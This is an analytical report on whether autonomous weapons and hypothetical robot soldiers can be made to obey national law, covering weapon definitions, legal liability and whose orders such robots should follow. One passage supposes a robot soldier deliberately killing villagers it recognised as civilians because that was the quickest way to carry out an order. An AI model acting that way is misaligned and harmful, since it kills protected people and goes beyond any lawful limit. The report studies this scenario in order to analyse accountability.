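# Can autonomous military robots be made to obey national law, and can their obedience be verified?

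## What is an autonomous military robot, and what would it mean for one to obey the law?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Computer-controlled examples, such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles, date from the early 1980s. A robot soldier, which nobody has built, would do a human soldier's whole job, from receiving orders to deciding how to carry them out. This report asks whether a state can make either kind of machine obey the state's own law, and whether anyone can verify that it does. Nearly all the evidence comes from existing weapons, which perform narrow tasks, but much of the argument is about robot soldiers.

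### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition depends on what the weapon does, not on its shape or technology. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses almost the same wording, describing a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means applying force to it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and advises states on it, describes how autonomous weapons work in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of warship. The user therefore knows what kind of target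 the weapon should strike, but not which one, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the description, with weight on a pressure plate as its target profile.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person watching its camera picks each target and fires. This is true even if an autopilot flies the drone to the area, or if the drone locks on to a vehicle the pilot has already picked. Software that only recommends targets is also excluded, as long as a person orders the strike. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the definition to include the programs that merge sensor feeds, assign targets and direct the drones. They have a point about any program that launches strikes without a person's approval,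 since it would select and engage targets in the plain sense of the words. But they expect such software soon and do not report that any is in service.

The hard cases are weapons that a person aims and then can no longer control. American policy calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that an operator sends at a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous. But a missile instructed to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even if its hardware is identical, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

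A person may also watch the weapon and be able to stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the common shorthand: a human "in the loop" selects the targets, a human "on the loop" can halt an attack, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. The American directive still counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In September 2026 government experts in Geneva adopted a common description, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says it leaves key questions open.

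### From ship guns to humanoids

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends a ship against missiles. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator turns on an automatic mode, and the gun selects and shoots them by algorithm. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons, often with fixed, predictable programming of this kind. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), names the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot air defences as other long-serving weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

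Armed forces currently use autonomous weapons in limited ways. According to the ICRC, they typically target missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them. Landmines are the main exception, and there are also contested reports of attacks on people.

Radar-seeking weapons show how small the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be. In Horowitz's example, a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires a missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot had a target in mind, although nobody controls it after launch and the radar may be on the roof of a school. The Israeli-made Harpy doesn't need anyone to have a particular radar in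 mind. As Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares signals with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

Sari's other example, the SPICE-250 from the Israeli firm Rafael, has a mode that compares camera images with learned features of a type of target. This is a significant step beyond detecting a hostile radar, which can be identified by its own signal. A camera captures only a target's appearance, which is indirect evidence of the facts that matter in law.

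Jamming is driving the move towards autonomous drones in Ukraine. Horowitz describes attack drones that a pilot flies by video link until jamming cuts the link, perhaps in the last kilometre. An onboard algorithm then completes the attack. If the pilot had already picked the target, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the drone searches for anything that matches a target library, it is autonomous for that last kilometre. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is already routine there, but that one small attack drone still typically takes three to six people to operate. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack. Yet they also call Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous". These statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" autonomy requires more than selecting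 and striking a target, and they give no test results showing how much the V2U does alone.

The nearest thing to a robot soldier is the Phantom, a humanoid made by the startup Foundation Future Industries. According to *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, the company sent two MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026 and tested them in supply and reconnaissance work. The company says this was the first operational use of humanoids in a war zone. The trials did not involve combat, and they mostly revealed weaknesses. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) lists short battery life, poor protection against water and dust, and a need for stronger joints and the ability to get up after a fall. According to 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів*, the company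 has also demonstrated unaided walking, heavy lifting and the handling of objects, but has yet to prove that the robot works reliably in rough terrain or in combat. Its American military contracts, worth about 24 million dollars, fund research rather than the purchase of a fleet.

For now the Phantom carries loads and scouts, though its maker may one day arm it. The chief executive has said that weapons tests could begin in 2027. The company says a human will keep the final decision to use force, but the Washington Examiner column *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that the company's robots "will need to make fully autonomous decisions in certain time-critical scenarios". Those two positions are hard to reconcile. The company's production plans also deserve some doubt, because it ran short of cash and paid wages late in late October 2026.

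### The law such a machine would have to keep

Several bodies of law govern a state's use of force. Constitutional law is the state's basic law, which sets out who holds power, including who may send troops into action, and which rights no official may override. Military law requires members of the armed forces to carry out lawful orders and provides courts to punish those who refuse. Ordinary criminal law applies to everyone, including soldiers, who commit murder if they kill a prisoner but not if they kill an enemy fighter in battle.

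The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, is the set of international rules on how war may be fought. Its customary rules bind every state, but its treaties bind only the states that accept them, so the law differs somewhat between armies. The United States, for example, never ratified Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that contains much of the law on attacks. States also issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when their forces may use force and often permit less than the law does. The US Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war, applicable treaties and its rules of engagement.

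Three rules on attacks matter most for these weapons.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be aimed only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A civilian truck is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front, but not while it carries fleeing villagers. Fighters who have surrendered, or whose wounds leave them defenceless, also may not be attacked.

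Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Even if the radar on the school roof is a military objective, attacking it is unlawful when children are inside and its loss would barely weaken the enemy.

Precautions are the duties to verify targets, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A drone crew about to hit a parked tank must call off the strike, if it can, when a full bus pulls up beside it and the likely deaths become excessive.

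The ICRC stresses that these rules are hard to reduce to a formula. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them, he keeps his protection, but if he means to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part, even though the two thefts could look the same to a camera.

### Three senses of "obey"

All of these duties fall on people, not weapons. Saying that a weapon obeys the law is shorthand for saying that it behaves in a way that allows the people who field it to meet their own duties. There are at least three ways to get such behaviour, and participants in the debate tend not to distinguish them.

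One is *compliance by circumstance*. The Phalanx, firing at missiles over open sea, stays within the law because its crew has put it where almost anything that matches its target profile is a lawful target. Its program doesn't need a concept of a civilian. This compliance can end when circumstances change. A landmine behind a fence on a guarded front line may harm only soldiers, but the same mine can kill a farmer years later if the fence is gone.

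In *compliance by constraint*, designers build in limits on what the weapon can do, such as a boundary on the map, a time after which it switches itself off, or a short list of permitted targets. Sari suggests a broader version, in which the weapon breaks off an attack whenever a strike would raise a legal question it cannot handle. He acknowledges that such a weapon would have to break off even when the only expected harm was to a civilian's parked car, because any harm to civilian property calls for a judgement of proportionality. Commanders might not want a weapon that breaks off so often.

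*Compliance by reasoning* would mean that a system works out what the law permits from the facts and the law, much as a trained officer does. Sari reports wide agreement that proportionality judgements are beyond current systems. Language models, AI systems trained on text that can read instructions and laws in ordinary language, are the obvious candidates. A robot soldier would almost certainly need some such ability, because its orders would come in ordinary language and nobody could list in advance every situation it might meet, though this is an inference, since no such robot exists. Horowitz told Schneider that the Pentagon was not using language models to run autonomous weapons and was not discussing doing so.

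There is disagreement about how much of the legally required work today's weapons already do. In his Lieber Institute article, Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four steps: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object is of that kind. For example, even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, the object on the sensor must still be confirmed as a launcher and not a civilian vehicle. With the Harpy, people decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, and the weapon does the other three steps after launch.

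The ICRC disagrees. It holds that people must make every legal assessment. Because nobody intervenes after activation, they must assess beforehand every strike the weapon could carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time in its run. Sari answers that at activation there is not yet a particular object to assess. He adds that the ICRC's position, taken strictly, would outlaw every autonomous weapon, which is further than the ICRC itself goes. He seems right that the checking physically happens in the machine. But the ICRC's demand still makes sense when applied to the commander, who has to know before launch that the machine's check will be good enough for that place, those hours and those targets. A smaller area and a shorter run make this easier to know.

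### Complying and being able to show it

Whether a weapon complies with the law depends on what it does, and verifying its compliance means giving someone good grounds to believe that it complies. A weapon may comply without anyone being able to show it. Suppose a drone has made fifty strikes and hit no civilian. If each strike had a 5 per cent chance of hitting a civilian, the drone would still have about a one in thirteen chance of such a record (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). This calculation assumes that the strikes are independent and made in similar conditions, but an enemy who uses decoys will change the conditions.

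Inspecting the machine's workings would help if people could understand them. The ICRC argues that a legal reviewer needs a weapon whose behaviour is understandable, predictable and explainable, and that a state must review the weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. It also argues that a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects acts unlawfully by using it. On that view, the drone with the spotless record may be illegal to use. The ICRC is campaigning for a new treaty, and it acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires. Still, its argument is strong for any commander who must decide before launch and cannot wait to see the weapon's record.

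Rules that are easy to verify tend to cover little of what the law requires. Engineers can test whether a drone switches itself off at a boundary on the map, but a drone that stays inside the boundary can still hit the wrong truck. A system that could reason about surrender, doubt and excessive harm would cover far more of the law, but reviewers would find it much harder to establish that it reasons correctly in situations nobody has tested.

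## Which national laws would apply to a robot soldier, and who answers if it breaks them?

American law places its duties on people and organisations, so a robot soldier could not commit a crime. The military's criminal code applies to the people it lists, mainly members of the armed forces. Most federal crimes apply to "whoever" commits them, a word that in federal statutes includes individuals and companies but not machines. When a robot kills someone unlawfully, a court has to examine what the people involved did and knew. Some lawyers propose placing legal duties on AI systems themselves, but for now a charge or lawsuit has to name a human being, a company or a government.

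The rules those people must follow depend heavily on where the robot is. In a foreign war, the law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill enemy fighters on sight. At home, soldiers who use force must follow much the same rules as the police.

### Force inside the United States

The Constitution limits what federal forces may do to people in the United States, including when those forces use robots. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking a person's life without due process of law. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, and shooting someone counts as a seizure. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed the ban on excessive force among rules he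 called "longstanding and clear".

A robot built for war would be poorly suited to these rules. Nobody may shoot a person on an American street just for matching a target profile. The robot or its operator would have to judge what that person was about to do.

A separate law, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce civilian law at home unless the Constitution or an Act of Congress expressly authorises it. The National Constitution Center's *Explaining the two historical acts in the National Guard controversy* gives the usual tests. Troops violate the Act if, for example, they take over the tasks of civil government or their work comes to "pervade" that of civilian officials. It can be hard to tell which tasks are forbidden. When President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in 2025, their instructions classed blocking a public road as law enforcement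 and forbade it, according to The Cipher Brief, which cites Judge Charles Breyer's opinion. Breyer ruled that September that the administration had nevertheless broken the Act. An appeals court put his ruling on hold two days later, according to States United's *Backgrounder*.

The rules for the same robot could also change from one day to the next. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* points out that the Act rarely covers National Guard troops, because they usually report to a state governor. A Guard robot could patrol a street on the governor's orders if state law allowed it. If the president then called its unit into federal service, the Act would apply and the patrol would probably have to stop.

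Robots might also open a loophole in the laws on military help to police, which Congress wrote on the assumption that an army needs soldiers to enforce the law. Congress allows the Pentagon to lend equipment to police forces, and its ban on direct military participation in arrests and searches refers to *members* of the armed services. A robot soldier is equipment, so a president could argue that lending a hundred robots to a federal police agency is no different from lending it a hundred trucks. The argument would be weaker if soldiers still commanded the robots, and the Fourth Amendment would apply in any case.

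There are also at least 26 exceptions, according to Selin (2026) in *The Insurrection Act is one of at least 26 legal loopholes*. The most important is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use the armed forces when he "considers" that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the courts (quoted in Brookings 2020). He must first issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. Presidents have used the law to enforce school desegregation. The last president to invoke it was George H. W. Bush, who sent 4,500 troops to Los Angeles during riots in 1992. Trump threatened to invoke it in January 2026.

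It is unclear how closely courts would check such a decision. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court treated the president's judgement that an emergency existed as conclusive, and Lawfare expects that case to be critical in any challenge to the Insurrection Act. Judges have recently been less deferential about a different statute, which lets the president take control of the National Guard. In December 2025 the Supreme Court decided that this statute probably applies only where the regular military could lawfully enforce the law but is unable to. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that Trump had exceeded his authority by taking over California's Guard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), the judges found that his claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles fell outside any "range of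 honest judgment". Stanford Law School's *Redefining Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) warns that these rulings could encourage presidents to send regular troops under the Insurrection Act instead.

States United's *Sharing the Facts About the Insurrection Act* explains that the military must still obey every other law when deployed under the Act. Invoking it would therefore not authorise soldiers or robots to kill at will.

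Prosecutors also do little to enforce the ban on military policing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* finds only a handful of known prosecutions and attributes compliance mostly to "military self-restraint". That should worry anyone planning to replace soldiers with robots, because a robot has no self-restraint unless someone builds it in, and an operation with fewer soldiers has fewer people who might object.

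### Military crimes and war crimes

The Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ) is the criminal code of the American armed forces. It applies to service members anywhere in the world, and military courts called courts-martial try the cases. The War Crimes Act is an ordinary federal statute that also applies to civilians. The maximum sentence is life in prison, or death if the victim dies.

Under the War Crimes Act, what counts as a war crime depends on the kind of war. The Act, as published in govinfo's *Title 18*, covers grave breaches of the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Dehn notes in the *William & Mary Law Review* that the grave-breach rules apply to international armed conflicts. For wars against armed groups, Congress wrote a separate list of crimes, which defines murder as intentionally killing people who take no active part in the hostilities. The intent requirement excludes "collateral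 damage" and deaths "incident to a lawful attack".

The accused's state of mind largely decides which offence, if any, a prosecutor can prove when a robot kills the wrong people.

| Offence | What a prosecutor must prove about the accused's mind |
|---|---|
| Murder as a war crime, in a war against an armed group | Intent to kill people who are taking no active part in the fighting |
| Murder under the UCMJ | Intent to kill or cause great bodily harm, or an inherently dangerous act showing wanton disregard for human life |
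| Involuntary manslaughter under the UCMJ | Culpable negligence, which is serious carelessness with disregard for the foreseeable danger to others |
| Negligent homicide under the UCMJ | Simple negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take |
| Dereliction of duty under the UCMJ | The accused knew of a duty, or should have known, and neglected it |

War crimes prosecutions also require a political decision. A senior Justice Department official must certify in writing that a prosecution is in the public interest, and no court can review that decision. The department brought its first charges under the War Crimes Act only in December 2023, against four men who had fought for Russia. American service members normally face a court-martial instead.

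### Why killing in war is not murder

A soldier who shoots an enemy soldier kills on purpose, which would be murder in almost any setting outside war. In a war between states, combatant privilege gives members of the armed forces a right to take part in the fighting, so the enemy may hold them as prisoners of war but may not try them for lawful attacks. Their own state's law protects them too. Under American military rules, for example, a killing in the proper performance of a legal duty is justified. In a war against an armed group, treaty law gives neither side combatant privilege, and American soldiers rely on this domestic justification.

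The privilege belongs to people because it protects against prosecution, and nobody can prosecute a rifle or a robot soldier. If a soldier kills a lawful target by sending a robot, the soldier's privilege covers the killing. A company engineer who launched the same attack from a laptop would not be protected, because civilians have no right to take part in the fighting. In a war between states, the enemy could try that engineer for murder even if every target was lawful. This matters for any army that relies on its supplier's staff to run its robots.

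Soldiers lose the protection when they commit war crimes, such as killing a prisoner or deliberately attacking civilians. They can also lose it by fighting disguised as civilians. It does not apply to ordinary policing, so an American soldier guarding a courthouse in Chicago cannot claim to be a combatant. A soldier who kills because of an honest and reasonable mistake is not a murderer. For example, an officer who attacks a house after careful checks have shown only fighters inside has not committed a crime just because the checks were wrong.

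### How Britain and Germany differ

Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, a British service member commits an offence by doing anything abroad that would be a crime in England and Wales. In 2013 a British court-martial convicted a marine, Alexander Blackman, of murder for shooting a wounded Taliban fighter in Afghanistan. An appeal court later reduced the conviction to manslaughter because of his mental state. The same law would make a British commander liable for gross negligence manslaughter if he sent out a robot despite an obvious and serious risk that it would kill civilians unlawfully.

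Germany has no standing military courts, so ordinary judges try its soldiers, including for crimes abroad. Its code of international crimes makes military commanders liable for failing to supervise their subordinates properly. The German constitution restricts the army at home more tightly than American law does, allowing the armed forces to act only in defence or where the constitution expressly permits it. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state may not treat innocent passengers as objects to sacrifice for others. Programming a robot to sacrifice some innocent people to save others in an emergency at home would face the same objection.

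A German case shows how hard it is to punish mistakes. In 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The strike killed perhaps a hundred people, many of them civilians. Federal prosecutors dropped the case because Klein had believed only insurgents were present. Victims' families sued for compensation, and in 2016 Germany's highest civil court held that the country's state liability law did not cover combat operations abroad.

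### A robot kills a family

Suppose the US Army is fighting an armed group in another country. A captain orders a robot soldier to guard a farm road for six hours at night and attack any fighters it finds there. A sergeant switches it on. Two hours later, a family of five walks down the road carrying lengths of irrigation pipe. The robot classifies them as armed fighters and kills them all. No one sees the family before the robot fires.

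The sergeant is the easiest person to identify, but someone else would probably be easier to convict. He meant the robot to kill fighters, so a prosecutor could not show the intent that murder requires. If the robot behaved as his training had led him to expect, he may not have been negligent either. But if a camera had shown him the children and he had decided not to press the stop button, he could face a manslaughter charge, or a murder charge if he plainly did not care whether they died.

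The captain made the more important decisions, because he chose the road, the hours and the robot. Lawyers often turn to *command responsibility*, which makes a commander guilty if he knew, or in many versions should have known, that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits this case badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and the robot cannot commit one. If the sergeant did nothing wrong, the captain had no crime to prevent or punish.

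A prosecutor could instead charge the captain with his own carelessness. Suppose a test report showed that, at night, the robot mistook one in twenty farmers carrying long tools for fighters. A captain who read the report and still sent the robot to a farm road might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter. If his duties required him to read the report and he didn't, negligent homicide or dereliction of duty would fit better. If the report showed no such problem and he had good reason to think the road was empty, he has probably committed no offence.

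The military sometimes brings criminal charges when someone attacks the wrong target. In 2002 an American pilot, Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers on a training exercise in Afghanistan, killing four, because he believed they were firing at him. The Air Force charged him with involuntary manslaughter but in the end found him derelict in his duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. More often nobody faces charges. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the people directing it mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. An Air Force investigation found errors but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished no one.

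The official who approved the robot is less directly involved in the killing. She may have signed off on its weapons review, which examines whether the military could lawfully use a new weapon. If she is an officer and ignored bad test results, she could face a dereliction charge. If she is a civilian, the military code will not normally apply to her, and a war crimes charge would again require intent. She can also argue that the captain sent the robot somewhere she had not approved.

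A programmer who secretly made the robot treat one ethnic group as fighters would have the intent for murder. With an ordinary bug, the programmer did not mean to kill anyone, may have written one small part of a huge system, and probably works for a company in the United States, outside military law. The family's lawyers would be much more interested in the company, because it might have to pay even if no one proved a crime.

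### Who has to pay

The family would find it very hard to sue the United States. No one can normally sue the government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many injuries that careless federal employees cause, but it has exceptions for injuries in foreign countries, combat in wartime and policy choices that the law leaves to officials, and all three could apply here.

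The family could not easily sue the captain or the sergeant either. In most negligence cases, a 1988 statute substitutes the government for the federal employee as the defendant, and the government's own immunities then usually end the claim. Early American courts made officers pay, as the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) recounts. In 1804 the justices held that a navy captain owed damages for seizing a Danish ship, even though he had acted on orders and in good faith.

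The remaining party is the manufacturer, which has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government about dangers it knew of. The defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward as the contract required. It does not usually protect a company that sold the military a stock product or made its own choice on a point the specifications did not cover.

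These conditions are hard to apply to a robot that learned from data to recognise fighters. The Army might specify an accuracy rate without approving the training images or the reasons for each decision. *Hencely* compares such a contract to an order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but leaves the construction to the seller. If the robot killed the family because the company had used poor training images, the company might have to defend itself at trial. If Army engineers had examined the weakness and accepted it, the company would be much better protected.

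In *Hencely*, a soldier wounded in a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan claimed that the contractor Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber, who worked there. The Supreme Court allowed his case to go ahead, by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the alleged failure. The dissenters warned that juries would end up judging military decisions.

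An older case about a weapon with automated functions is less encouraging. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, using the Aegis air defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Some of the families sued the United States and the makers of Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), reasoning that a military at war owes no duty of care to those it deliberately attacks, and that its suppliers should not owe one either.

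*Hencely* leaves room to argue about how far that reasoning extends to robots. It would protect contractors, at most, for "the military's own conduct or decision". People aboard the *Vincennes* decided to fire, but the robot on the farm road selected the family itself. The company would argue that the Army decided to attack whomever the robot selected. The family's lawyers would answer that the Army ordered an attack on fighters and got a defective product that attacked farmers. The family seems to have the better argument if the robot fell short of what the Army ordered, but no court has decided a case like this.

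Under international law, a state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, and it can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. That responsibility covers the robot's actions, because the Army sent it. But the killing must breach a rule of international law, and the family's government might have to show that the Army failed to take feasible precautions before using the robot there. The family could not normally sue the United States in their own country's courts, because states are generally immune from suits there over their armed forces' acts in war. Their government would have to press the claim. After Iran took the *Vincennes* case to the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay about 62 million dollars to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

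### Is there a responsibility gap?

Many critics believe autonomous weapons will lead to deaths for which nobody is responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow popularized this argument in 2007. He argued that if a machine chooses its own targets in ways people cannot predict, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that international criminal law generally requires intent, and he doubts that anyone intends the deaths autonomous weapons cause by mistake. His example is a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, which he describes as selecting "a target category, not a victim." The drone was flying with no link to them when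 it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

The usual reply is that commanders remain answerable for the weapons they release. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt made this case in 2013, arguing that a person decides to use the weapon even if no one controls each attack. The ICRC also holds that people stay accountable for judging whether their attacks are lawful, though its position paper deliberately does not address how to hold them to account.

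The reply works well for most weapons in use today, because their limits let a commander foresee what could go wrong. A commander who takes an obvious risk can be guilty of negligence without intending any particular death. The Russian drone is also less puzzling than it first appears, because people chose to attack a petrol station, and a court could examine whether they knew civilians were nearby and took proper care. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more persuasive about evidence. If a jammed drone keeps no record of what its sensors detected, investigators may never learn whether it malfunctioned or did what its operators expected.

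It also matters what one counts as a gap. If a well-tested robot makes a rare mistake that no careful person could have foreseen, it seems right that nobody goes to prison, and the same holds for a human soldier's reasonable mistake. The Kabul strike shows that armies were already leaving deaths like these unpunished when people chose the targets. Robots could make this more common by spreading the decisions among more people, each doing only a small part of the work.

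The gap would be much wider if a robot did something that would be murder if a soldier did it. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam. Suppose a robot soldier recognised the people in a village as civilians and killed them anyway, because that was the quickest way to carry out an order to secure the area. If its commander had no warning that it might do this, no one would be guilty of murder. Someone in the supply chain might be charged with negligence, but that would not describe a deliberate killing. Today's narrow weapons are not capable of this kind of wrongdoing, but a robot soldier with broad discretion might be, and then I would not expect the usual reply to be enough.

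New laws could make it easier to hold someone responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants binding duties for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. A legislature could also make it a crime to release a robot without adequate evidence of how it behaves, so that prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone foresaw a particular massacre.

### The same killing on an American street

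If the robot had killed the family in Chicago, a belief that they were fighters would not be enough to justify the shooting. They would also have to seem to pose an immediate and serious threat, which five people walking along with pipes do not. The killing could therefore be unlawful even if the robot had classed them correctly, for instance as members of a rebel group on their way home.

Illinois could also charge the soldiers under its own homicide laws, although federal personnel are immune if federal law authorised what they did and they did no more than was necessary and proper. Federal prosecutors could use a civil rights law against officials who wilfully deprive people of their constitutional rights, but an honest failure to notice a software fault would not be wilful.

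The family would have a better chance of compensation from the government. The exception for foreign countries would not apply, nor would the exception for combat unless the country was at war. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court revived a lawsuit by a family whose Atlanta house FBI agents had raided by mistake, but it left a lower court to decide whether the exception for policy choices still blocked the claim. The government would probably argue that this exception covers the choice of which robots to deploy. Suing individual federal soldiers for violating the Constitution would be harder, because the Supreme Court has almost stopped allowing new kinds of claims for damages against federal officials. If the robot belonged to a National Guard unit under the governor's command, the family could sue the state personnel responsible under a federal civil rights statute. Those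 personnel might still have qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right. That might be hard to show, because no earlier case would have involved a robot.

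## Whom should a robot soldier obey, and when should it refuse?

A human soldier obeys a chain of officers, but the law expects him to refuse some of their orders. A robot soldier would treat as an order whatever its designers had programmed it to, so someone would have to decide in advance whose commands it should obey and which it should refuse. A president, a cabinet and the courts usually want an army to do the same things, so the decision would matter mainly when they disagree or when one of them breaks the law.

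### One order, four loyalties

Suppose a president who expects to lose an election orders a company of robot soldiers to fire on a peaceful, unarmed crowd at an opposition rally in the capital.

Robots loyal to the head of state check that an order to fire is genuine, then carry it out. They have *singular loyalty*, meaning they are openly designed to obey one person or small group ahead of the law or the institution. Armies have asked the same of human soldiers. From August 1934, German soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name (Grimal and Pollard, *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, 2021).

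Robots built to obey the government as a whole would need more than the president's word. The order might have to come through the defence minister and the general staff. The robots would then stay where they are if the minister refused to pass it on, but they would fire if the cabinet backed the president.

Robots loyal to the constitution would refuse an order to shoot a peaceful crowd, whoever signed it, because under the American rules in the Chicago example above, such a crowd poses no threat that would justify shooting. A constitution can't command troops, so these robots would still take everyday orders from officials, but they would rank the constitution's limits above any official's orders.

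If robots are loyal to their manufacturer, their behavior depends on what the company wants. They might refuse an order to attack civilians because the company forbids such attacks. That would be the right result, but voters would have had no say in the company's rule. The robots might also fire if the company's chief executive supports the president. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of this conflict. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, publicly disagreed over which guardrails should constrain the military's use of AI. A supplier limiting the use of its product is far from a company controlling an army, but both raise the question of who has final authority.

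The constitutional robots have the hardest task. If three gunmen in the crowd start shooting at the police, robots with singular loyalty can go on firing at everyone, but constitutional robots have to identify the gunmen and hold their fire if they can't stop them without killing others in the crowd.

In the United States, military officers swear to support the Constitution. Enlisted soldiers swear that too, but also promise to obey the president and their officers in accordance with military law. When those promises conflict, what a soldier should do depends on the law on orders.

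### What the law asks of human soldiers

American military law presumes that an order connected with a military duty is lawful. A soldier who disobeys an order he believes is unlawful risks a judge later ruling that it was lawful. In Britain, disobeying a lawful command is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Soldiers are normally expected to obey because they usually know less than their commanders, and hesitation can get people killed. Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* contrasts a pilot ordered to drop a bomb with a platoon leader ordered to shoot a prisoner. The pilot should normally obey because he can't check the intelligence from his cockpit, while the platoon leader should refuse because he can already see everything he needs to know.

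His order is *manifestly unlawful*, meaning that its illegality is obvious to an ordinary soldier. The duty to refuse such orders is part of customary international law, so it binds every army, and a soldier who obeys one can't escape punishment by blaming his superior. Lieutenant Calley told his court-martial that he had been following orders at My Lai, but the court convicted him. The test was whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that the order was unlawful.

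The best-known description of manifest illegality comes from an Israeli trial. In October 1956, on the eve of the Sinai campaign, the authorities put Arab villages under a curfew with almost no warning. Villagers from Kafr Qasim were still in their fields and didn't know about it. Israeli forces had orders to shoot anyone who broke the curfew, and they killed 49 people on their way home, according to Al-Monitor (2016). Judge Benjamin Halevy ruled that the soldiers should have refused, because manifest illegality must "wave like a black flag over the given order". He meant a wrong that anyone can see without legal training. *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013) credits the trial with establishing the doctrine in Israeli military law.

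In several villages near Kafr Qasim, local commanders under the same orders refused to carry them out and let late workers go home. The orders were equally illegal in every village, and whether people died depended on which officer received them.

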